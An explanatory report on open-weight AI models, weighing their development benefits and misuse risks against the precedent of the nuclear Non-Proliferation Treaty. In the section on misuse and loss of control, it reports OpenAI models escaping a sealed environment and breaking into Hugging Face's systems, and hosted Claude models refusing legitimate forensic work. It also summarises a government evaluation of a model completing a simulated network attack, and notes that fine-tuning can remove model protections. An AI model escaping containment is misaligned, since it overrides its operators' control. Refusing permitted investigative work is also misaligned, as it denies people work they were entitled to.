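# Open-weight AI models: development claims, safety risks and the precedent of the nuclear nonproliferation bargain

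## What open-weight models are and what the dispute is about

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are available for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot take it back. Many governments and civil-society groups say that developing countries are entitled to open-weight models. Others reply that releasing the most capable models this way is irreversible and spreads the means of doing serious harm. Both sides cite as a precedent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which since 1970 has combined restrictions on a dangerous technology with a promise to share its peaceful uses.

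### Weights, running and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large calculation. The computer turns a piece of text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights, which are also numbers, to predict the next fragment of text. It repeats this step until the answer is complete. During training, the developer's machines adjust the weights repeatedly until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. The weights then store whatever the model has picked up about grammar, medicine or computer code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treat the weights as the key component for managing risk, because they are the product of very costly training and a user needs them to repurpose the model.

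The end product is a file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), which fits on a portable hard drive. Running the model is harder than copying it, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends clusters of 64 or more AI chips. Other open-weight models are far smaller. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, runs on a PC or Mac with a single graphics card, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026).

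Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It starts from the finished weights and usually needs only a small fraction of the data and computing power used in the original training. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese firm Alibaba.

### A clinic's translation assistant, rented and owned

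A district clinic might want an AI assistant to translate consultations because its nurses speak the national language and many of its patients do not.

The clinic could use hosted access, which means using a model over the internet while the provider keeps the weights. A nurse speaks into a tablet, which sends the words to the provider's data centre, possibly on another continent. The model runs there and sends back the translation. The clinic needs no special equipment and always gets the provider's current version. But everything the patients say about themselves passes through the provider's machines. The provider can change the model, raise the price or close the account, and its government may order it to. The assistant also stops working whenever the connection fails.

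Or the clinic could download a small open-weight model and run it on its own computer. Patients' words then stay in the building, and the assistant works during an internet outage. If the model handles the local language badly, which is likely for a language with little text online, a technician can fine-tune it on consultations that bilingual staff have translated. The assistant also keeps working if the model's developer goes bankrupt or falls under sanctions. But the clinic has to buy and repair the computer, check that the model translates dosages correctly, and install newer versions.

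Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes similar real cases. East African farmers use their phones to find out what is wrong with a cassava plant, even where there is no signal, and a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. States reason similarly about their own systems. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese legal scholars worry that a foreign hosted model sends data abroad, escapes inspection and can stop at any moment. A model hosted by a domestic provider removes the first two worries, but the provider can still end the service, so only having the weights removes all three.

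As a middle course, a local company can download the weights and host the model for the clinic. The clinic then depends on a host again, but it can replace that host because a competitor can download the same weights.

### What the developer gives up

Everyone gets the same file, so each benefit to the clinic also reduces the developer's control. Patients' words stay inside the building, but the developer also can't see what a criminal types into another copy. Nobody can take the model away from the clinic or from an attacker, even after the developer has learned who the attacker is. The clinic can rely on its version staying the same, but for the same reason the developer can't repair a flaw in copies already released. Fine-tuning that teaches the model a dialect can also remove its model protections, which are the refusals, filters and training choices meant to stop it from helping with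 harm.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the benefits and drawbacks of releasing weights. Anyone with the weights can host the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Developers lose the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve protections as people find ways around them, choose who uses the model and withdraw it. Because these losses are permanent, Özcan and colleagues say open-weight models have "no undo button".

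The release of Kimi K3 shows how a developer loses control over a model when it publishes the weights. Moonshot launched K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July, according to Cheung and Wang. During those eleven days, the company could have filtered, patched or withdrawn K3 for every user. It can now do so only for people who use its service. Chinese developers have begun to treat this interval as a last chance for checks. Z.ai, another Chinese company, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of K3's successor.

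The benefit to the holder is also limited. A copy of the weights lasts indefinitely, but it becomes outdated, and having one does not entitle the holder to newer models.

### Open-weight and open-source

Journalists and companies often call these models "open-source", which overstates what they disclose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires the developer of an open-source AI system to also publish the training code and a description of the data detailed enough for others to rebuild the system. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with such a description. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, does name some fully open models, including OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, and EleutherAI's Pythia. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models between fully open and open-weight, because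 Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data.

Licences also differ. Moonshot AI published the K3 weights with a licence that lets anyone run, copy, modify and fine-tune the model for free. But companies that sell access to AI models and have group revenue above 20 million US dollars over twelve months must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The clinic uses the model only internally, so it would not need to pay or get permission.

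The weights matter most in the dispute over access. Anyone who has them can use and adapt a model without knowing how its developer built it, so the weights alone provide most of the practical benefit and create most of the danger. Licence terms do little to prevent harmful uses. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A holder who has only the weights cannot rebuild the model, examine its training data, or produce its successor. A country in that position can keep using the model because nobody can confiscate it, but still depends on a foreign laboratory for the next one.

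### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, as when a criminal directs it to break into a company's network. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, tested Kimi K3 on a similar attack against a simulated corporate network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and its model protections did not prevent it from trying. The simulation was easier than most real targets because it had no active defenders and the testers gave the model initial access to the network.

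Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot correct or stop. It can happen even when the operators mean well. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped the sealed environment in which the company was running them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models. The episode ended, so it was at most a small and temporary loss of control. Open release did not cause it, because OpenAI keeps those models' weights private. But open release can make such behaviour harder to stop, because a provider can switch off a model it hosts, while nobody can switch off every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

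The investigation of the break-in showed a disadvantage of hosted models. Hugging Face first tried hosted Claude models, which refused a large part of the work because their protections treated studying an attack like launching one. The investigators then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which helped them work out how the intrusion had happened.

### Where things stand in late 2026

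As of early December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are American and closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind.

The newest measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models, dated 3 December, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the day a closed model first reached that score. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi K3 trailed by 95 days at its release in July, when Moonshot conceded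 that it was weaker overall than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

These figures depend on the date, the index and the models compared. The lag for K3.1 Pro was 64 days when its weights came out and had grown to 93 only because 29 more days had passed. It lengthens daily until the next strong open release shortens it. Using a different index, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, ahead of K3.1 Pro at its October launch. These comparisons also leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the distance to the best model in existence is larger than the published lag. Averages over a longer period are steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had run four months behind since January.

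Open-weight models are further behind in hacking, the ability that currently worries governments most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and adds that skill in cyberattack and defence grew faster than the company had expected. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But it compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026. That month, two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had recorded, and it warned against assuming that open-weight models would repeat them. The test of K3 supports this caution, since K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the most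 capable American models.

The gap is therefore a few months for general ability and perhaps half a year for hacking. AISI regards this as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed systems before comparable abilities become available without the same protections. The short gap also means that a government that wants its own model can download one close to the best for free, at least as long as Chinese companies keep publishing them. Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent a year later, according to a study cited in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026).

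### The question

The dispute is about the most capable models, present and future. Hardly anyone objects to a clinic holding a small translation model. People disagree about who may hold which models, on what conditions, and what those who refuse access owe to those they refuse. For example, a model that can break into networks could be made available to anyone with an internet connection, only to vetted institutions, or to nobody outside the company that made it. If a few governments or companies decide this for everyone else, the countries they turn away will ask for something in return, perhaps hosted access or a share of the computing power needed to build and run models, along with a credible promise that neither will be cut off in the next diplomatic dispute. States without nuclear weapons made a very similar demand of the nuclear powers in the 1960s.

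## The nuclear bargain and the dispute over its terms

The international trade in civilian nuclear technology grew out of a speech that President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to a new international agency for use in medicine, farming and power generation. In 1954 Congress relaxed the law that had kept most nuclear knowledge secret. The United States then began supplying research reactors, fuel and training, as did other exporters. The American program was called Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started work in Vienna in 1957. It promotes nuclear technology and checks that recipients do not use it for military purposes. These checks, known as IAEA safeguards, consist of accounting for nuclear material and inspecting the places that hold it.

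Civilian and military work overlap most in enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need. The same machines can enrich uranium further, to the roughly 90 per cent suited to a bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in new fuel or in a weapon. Both are stages of the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to waste disposal. A country can operate nuclear power stations without doing either if it can buy fuel.

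### The treaty of 1968

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. An Irish resolution of 1961 had already called for an agreement that nuclear states would not hand over weapons and other states would not acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiations in Geneva and wrote the drafts together. The first drafts dealt only with nonproliferation. According to a book review from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the articles on peaceful use and disarmament were added after states without nuclear weapons joined the talks.

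The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The official text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Any other country joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

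The five promise in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The other parties promise in Article II not to receive or make such weapons, or seek help in making them. Under Article III they accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, a duty the five do not share. No party may export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. The inspectors must avoid "hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties".

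Article IV contains the promise of technology. Its first paragraph rules out any interpretation of the treaty that would affect "the inalienable right of all the Parties" to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". Parties hold this right "without discrimination", but must exercise it "in conformity with Articles I and II". The second paragraph commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and gives each party the right to take part. Parties able to do so must also help develop peaceful applications, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world".

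Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline and no warhead numbers. A 2015 Chatham House paper attributes this vagueness to a reluctance to make the nonproliferation duties depend on specific disarmament measures. The paper adds that some of the states pressing hardest for disarmament when the treaty was being negotiated had nuclear ambitions of their own.

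Many diplomats read these articles together as the nonproliferation bargain, in which non-nuclear states forgo nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology and disarmament by the nuclear powers. An inspector can check whether a country has diverted uranium, but nobody can measure whether an exchange of technology was the "fullest possible". The non-nuclear states also gave up a source of leverage in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Its initial term was twenty-five years, and they could have made its renewal depend on what the nuclear powers had delivered.

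### Two readings of the "inalienable right"

Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. The law journal article *What's Intent Got to Do With It?* says the drafters knew about both and deliberately left them out so that governments on each side could present the wording at home as a victory. Lawyers have argued ever since about what the omission means. Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, and Christopher Ford, a lawyer who had represented the United States in treaty meetings, have made the fullest cases for the opposing readings. The think tank Carnegie (2011) hosted a debate between them and summarised their positions.

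Joyner starts from the Lotus principle, a rule of international law named after a 1927 shipping case, which says that a state may do whatever the law does not forbid. The treaty forbids making nuclear weapons but not enriching uranium, so he concludes that every party may develop the whole fuel cycle, subject only to Articles I and II. He also treats nonproliferation, disarmament and peaceful use as equal purposes of the treaty, because the non-nuclear states would not have accepted nonproliferation without the other two.

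Ford answers that the words "in conformity with" amount to a waiver, because states that joined the treaty agreed to limit their nuclear activities, and their earlier freedom no longer determines what they may do. In the Hudson Institute's *Misinterpreting the NPT*, the text of his remarks at the debate, he adds that Article IV covers the production of "energy", which need not include the production of fuel. The negotiators also rejected a Mexican proposal for a right to use nuclear energy "in any manner". Ford calls the treaty silent on enrichment, and contends only that a lawyer could reasonably read it as limiting the right to technology that inspectors can adequately safeguard.

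Senate testimony from 1968 weakens Ford's narrower reading. William Foster, who headed the American arms control agency, said that neither enriching uranium nor stockpiling it for a peaceful programme would violate Article II, so long as IAEA safeguards applied. James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy analyst, quotes him in *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) reports that American negotiators told other governments the same. Goodman spent thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, so this is a concession from the suppliers' side.

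The record supports Ford on the duty to supply. A right to build something does not oblige anyone else to sell the parts, and suppliers can keep their own promise under Article I only if they can refuse a customer. Goodman points out that several countries proposed amendments spelling out rights to fuel-cycle technology and obligations to supply fuel, and that the negotiators adopted none. The United States also said at the time that the "fullest possible exchange" would not override its export laws. Joyner concedes that the second paragraph only "arguably" requires suppliers to provide technology on demand, and Ford uses this against him.

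The evidence therefore supports a middle position. A country that keeps its promises may enrich uranium, but cannot demand the equipment from others.

It is harder to say what happens to the right when a country breaks the inspection rules. The first paragraph of Article IV refers to Articles I and II but not to Article III, which contains the duty to accept inspections. Joyner concludes that a supplier may not make its recognition of the right conditional on compliance with a safeguards agreement. Goodman replies that secret nuclear work destroys the presumption that a programme is peaceful, which makes Article II relevant again. Foster had proposed judging a programme by its purpose, but Acton doubts that anyone can determine purpose in practice. Although inspectors can count uranium, governments have to infer what it is for.

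### Whether there was one bargain

Historians have questioned whether the negotiators traded nuclear abstinence for technology at all. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) discusses a collection of archival studies edited by Roland Popp and Andreas Wenger. In the collection, Dane Swango finds that Article IV was a very small concession for the United States, which was already exporting nuclear technology where this served its wider interests and continued to do so on the same basis. Gavin doubts that either superpower took its obligations under Articles IV and VI very seriously. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from friends as well as enemies, and used sanctions and alliance guarantees to that end. Popp concludes that the treaty itself made a difference, though a limited one at first.

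Horovitz and Schneider (2026), in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, use this to explain why the treaty has lasted. They argue that its strategic core is a set of promises among the non-nuclear states, each of which forgoes the bomb because it expects its neighbours to do the same. They consider the promises of technology and disarmament a political and diplomatic addition. On this view, a government that is bitterly disappointed about reactor exports can still have strong reason to stay in the treaty.

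Jonathan Hunt's dissertation, *Into the bargain*, disputes accounts that attribute the treaty to the power of Washington and Moscow or to the thaw between them. It credits countries without nuclear weapons with writing their own preferences into the treaty. Hunt's account and Swango's conflict less than they seem to, because Swango's evidence concerns what the United States gave up, not what Mexico or Nigeria believed it was getting. One party can give up almost nothing by agreeing to a clause that is the reason another party signs. Gheorghe also notes that the collection lacks an account of how Soviet thinking about Article IV developed.

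### India's test and the exporters' club

India had joined the negotiations but refused to sign, objecting to a permanent division between countries allowed nuclear weapons and countries denied them. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for IAEA inspections. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. That claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear charges, and Article V of the treaty promised non-nuclear parties the benefits of such explosions. Canada rejected the explanation and cut off nuclear cooperation.

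India had not joined the treaty, so it had not violated it. Exporters still concluded that they could not rely on a customer's promises alone. According to Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist who studies the nuclear market, intense competition among suppliers from the 1950s played a key part in India's programme, and by the 1970s it looked likely to help other countries follow. West Germany, for example, agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil a complete fuel cycle and then resisted American pressure to cancel.

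The main exporters began meeting in London to set common rules, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part although it had not joined the treaty. The group's first guidelines, published in 1977, required IAEA safeguards on exports and urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group added controls on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. It also began to require full-scope safeguards, meaning that a customer had to open all its peaceful nuclear facilities to inspection, not only the imported ones.

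In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added conditions on enrichment and reprocessing exports, which Joyner sets out in Arms Control Wonk's *Joyner on the NSG* (2011). A buyer must belong to the treaty, comply fully with its safeguards agreement and, in most cases, accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Even then, suppliers are to follow a general "policy of restraint". Joyner argues that the group has rewritten the nonproliferation bargain without consulting the other side.

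### Tarapur and the promise of fuel

The best-known case of a supplier changing its terms is the Tarapur power station, on the coast north of Mumbai. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply the station's enriched uranium for thirty years, and India agreed to use only American fuel there and accept inspections of the plant. General Electric built the two reactors, which began generating power in 1969.

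In March 1978 the United States adopted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state conditional on full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all its nuclear facilities. After a grace period of about two years, the condition also applied to existing agreements. India, which counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state despite its 1974 test, refused to open some of its other facilities. Its government replied that it had kept the terms at Tarapur, and that one party to a contract could not alter it by passing a law at home. American supporters of the act argued that India's test had relied on a loose reading of "peaceful" in one agreement, and they saw no reason to keep supplying fuel on trust under another.

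In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, refused two shipments of the fuel. President Jimmy Carter overruled it, the House of Representatives voted to block the shipments, and the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the United States and India agreed on France as a replacement supplier. France stopped supplying fuel when the original agreement expired in 1993, and India turned to China and later to Russia.

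India kept its electricity because the station stayed open throughout, but it lost assurance of supply, a credible promise that access, once granted, will not be withdrawn for political reasons. Such a promise is hard for a supplier to make, because a guarantee that no later law could override would also have required the United States to keep delivering fuel after another Indian nuclear test.

### The exemption for India

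The rule on full-scope safeguards kept India largely out of the nuclear market until the United States decided it wanted India as a partner. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed in 2005 to resume civilian nuclear trade, and Congress changed American law the following year. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from the rule after several smaller members held out for stricter conditions.

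India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and continue its voluntary moratorium on testing. It did not have to join the treaty, give up its weapons or stop producing material for more. With Tarapur in mind, Indian negotiators also obtained American support for a strategic fuel reserve that could keep India's reactors running during a future interruption in supply.

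Supporters argued that the arrangement brought more reactors under inspection and that India had not spread the technology to others. Critics answered that India was getting the trade that other countries had earned by renouncing nuclear weapons, without renouncing anything itself. Article III did not prohibit the trade, because it requires safeguards only on the exported material. But when the parties extended the treaty in 1995, they agreed that new supply deals should require both full-scope safeguards and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. The exemption set aside that political agreement for one country and weakened the suppliers' claim to be applying a general rule.

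### Iran's enrichment

Iran joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state and has claimed a right to enrich uranium under Article IV. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done undeclared nuclear work. The agency's board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards obligations in 2005, and UN sanctions followed. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran agreed to temporarily limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above the level its power reactors need. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026.

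Neither side had given way on enrichment by the end of the year. In mid-November a foreign ministry spokesman said Iran would not give up a right the treaty guarantees, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate's *إيران* (2026). Five days later President Donald Trump said Iran wanted a deal, but not one acceptable to him (Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026)). In early December Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a proposed limit of 3 per cent, arguing that no binding international instrument sets such a ceiling (state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026)).

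The treaty contains no such number, but Goodman argues that a country's freedom to enrich depends on whether it has complied with Articles I to III, and on that point Iran's undeclared work counts heavily against it. The attacks raise a difficulty for the other side. Horovitz and Schneider note that critics saw them as an affront to the treaty because the targets included declared facilities under IAEA safeguards, where inspectors had found no sign that material was being diverted. Governments that value inspections as protection against suspicion could reasonably question how much the inspections protected Iran.

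### The charge of discrimination

Developing countries have combined these episodes into a general complaint. The Non-Aligned Movement, whose members are mostly developing states, has objected to the Nuclear Suppliers Group from the beginning. Joyner reports that members regard the group as a cartel with no mandate from the treaty, and believe it has steadily added conditions to access they had already earned under the treaty. At the 2015 Review Conference, Iran spoke for the movement and claimed a right to "a full national nuclear fuel-cycle". It also called unilateral controls on dual-use exports a violation of the treaty, as Ford recounts with disapproval in New Paradigms Forum's *The 2015 NPT Review Conference and the Nonproliferation Regime*.

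The complaint is also about favouritism. Japan, an American ally, has long had enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Horovitz and Schneider report that the United States now allows South Korea, another ally, to enrich and reprocess for civilian purposes. In a later book, *The Nuclear Club*, Hunt grants that the system has mostly kept peaceful technology from violent use, but argues that it did so by perpetuating a hierarchy among nations.

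Suppliers reply that controls make trade possible, because no government would export reactors freely if it expected them to end up in weapons programmes. They also say they have reasons for treating customers differently. In an official American statement of 2005, which appears in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, Ford urged exporters to look for warning signs, such as a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes but a lot of sense for weapons. Suppliers have also offered fuel in place of the technology to make it, including through arrangements such as the IAEA's fuel bank. When Bush proposed in 2004 to guarantee fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, some governments suspected an attempt to take away their rights.

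Goodman finds little empirical evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights. Annual IAEA spending on technical assistance rose from 2.5 million dollars in 1968 to 156 million in 2024, about 50 percent more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. Six countries had nuclear power in 1968, and more than thirty have it now. These figures contradict the claim that suppliers kept the benefits of nuclear energy to themselves, but not the narrower complaint that exporters refuse to share enrichment technology, since a country can be refused it and still receive radiotherapy machines and even a power station. Exporters refuse it as a deliberate policy, and the parties disagree about whether this is a breach or a precaution.

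### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's parties meet about every five years to review how it is working, and adopt a final document only by consensus. The eleventh conference, with 130 delegations, ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without adopting one. The previous two conferences also ended without one, in 2015 over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

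This time the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid disputes by keeping the text short. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that delegations cut it from thirteen pages to eight. The deepest cuts were to the language on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the passages that were removed or weakened, including criticism of the expansion of nuclear arsenals and a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which had expired in February.

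The final obstacle was a line stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Every non-nuclear-weapon state has already made that promise in Article II. The United States insisted on keeping the line, while Iran objected to being named and to the removal of earlier wording that condemned the attacks on its facilities. Do withdrew the draft rather than make either government veto it in public. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage, and Iran's delegate accused the United States, Britain and France of violating their duty to disarm.

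Do called a third failure disastrous for the treaty. Horovitz and Schneider disagree, noting that delegations stressed in their closing statements how much they valued the treaty, and that most had been ready to accept even a weak text. Supportive speeches are easy to make, but the membership record also favours Horovitz and Schneider's view, since the treaty has 191 parties and only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal. The two see greater danger in nuclear-armed states using their arsenals to shield wars of conquest, and in allies losing faith in American protection. The next Review Conference is in 2031.

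## The case for open models as a development right

The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least gave developing countries an article to argue from, but no treaty promises anyone an AI model. People who claim a development right to open models, meaning an entitlement based on their country's need for the technology, have to draw on older human-rights law, recent UN and summit texts, and moral argument.

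The fullest recent version of this case is the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which the intergovernmental body of developing countries delivered at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. It argues that AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for the global South. Most developing countries cannot yet build or govern AI, and they risk depending on foreign systems trained on their own national data. Ten days later, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi made the claim in moral terms, calling AI an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" and warning against "creating new historical injustice". Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) said the phrase draws on an old Chinese narrative about the harm a country suffers when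 it misses a technological revolution.

The strongest argument for open models as a development right begins with the fact that people everywhere wrote the text the models learned from, yet a few companies in two countries control the results. Countries that missed earlier industrial revolutions stayed poor for generations, and a country that can only rent AI may do the same. Unlike supplying reactor fuel, copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and takes nothing from those who already have them. The argument concludes that anyone who withholds the weights should justify that decision to the rest of the world.

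### Four grounds for the claim

This argument combines four grounds, and they do not all support the same demand.

One argument is economic. High-income countries have 17 per cent of the world's people but produce 87 per cent of notable AI models and attract 91 per cent of the venture capital, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. Open models let firms elsewhere start without that capital. The Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons adapted a Chinese model to about a million legal files and built a service that makes paper court records searchable. He told Xinhua (*Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions*, 2026) that this cost roughly 25,000 dollars, and that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost over a million. The estimate is his own and Xinhua is Chinese state media, but even if he overstated the price of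 the alternative tenfold, it would still have cost four times as much. Open weights keep prices low because any host can offer the same model, but subsidised hosted access could also have given Simons the low price he needed.

Self-determination is a separate argument, because a discount doesn't protect a customer from being cut off. In *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital-rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) calls openness "a path to long-term independence". The South Centre wants open-source AI partly to avoid "lock-in to any single tech ecosystem". India's experience at Tarapur is the obvious precedent, and having the weights does matter here. But they secure only one layer, since a ministry that runs a downloaded model on rented foreign servers can still lose the servers. Africa Is a Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026) describes AI sovereignty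 more broadly, as authority over infrastructure, procurement, standards and rules.

The third ground is language and culture. English is the language of 19 per cent of the world's people and 45 per cent of its web addresses, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), and models reflect the imbalance. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that African developers could fine-tune it for Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. The mismatch also affects health advice. ImpactAlpha's *From apps to infrastructure, African startups are building AI for Africa* quotes Yulia Sidorova, whose company Cliniva offers such advice by chat, as saying that "my patients are completely invisible to foreign models". She said that a pregnancy in rural Kenya differs clinically from one in London. Cliniva built its service partly on MedGemma,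 a set of open medical models from Google. This ground supports a right to alter models, but it gives little support to a claim on the most capable ones, because a developer can do much of this work with small models.

The last argument is that developing countries should get a fair return on their data. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned countries against becoming mere data mines for foreign companies, according to Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*. The South Centre proposes classing training data as a "sovereign resource" so that developing countries control its extraction and share in the proceeds.

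Open release is a strange way to settle that debt, because it gives the same file to the communities that supplied the data and to a rich company that supplied none. Some of those communities may also prefer less openness. *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024) describes how hard it is to keep language data open and representative while leaving the people who provide it some control. A country that treats its archives as a sovereign resource might reasonably ask for royalties or keep the archives out of the training data.

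### What the international texts promise

None of the texts on which claimants usually rely mentions weights. Only one of them binds governments, and it dates from 1966.

In Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the parties recognise everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Article 2(1) obliges each party to work towards the covenant's rights with the resources it has, including through international assistance and cooperation. China, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models, ratified the covenant in 2001 and is bound by it. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so the covenant does not bind the country whose companies have the strongest models overall and do not release their weights.

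The Declaration on the Right to Development is more directly relevant to the claim but has less legal force, because UN General Assembly declarations do not bind states. The Assembly adopted it in 1986 by 146 votes to one, with the United States against and eight countries abstaining. It calls development an "inalienable human right", using the same adjective as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and describes international cooperation as essential to giving developing countries the means they need. It does not deal with any particular technology. In 2023 the UN Human Rights Council sent the Assembly a draft covenant that would turn the right into treaty law.

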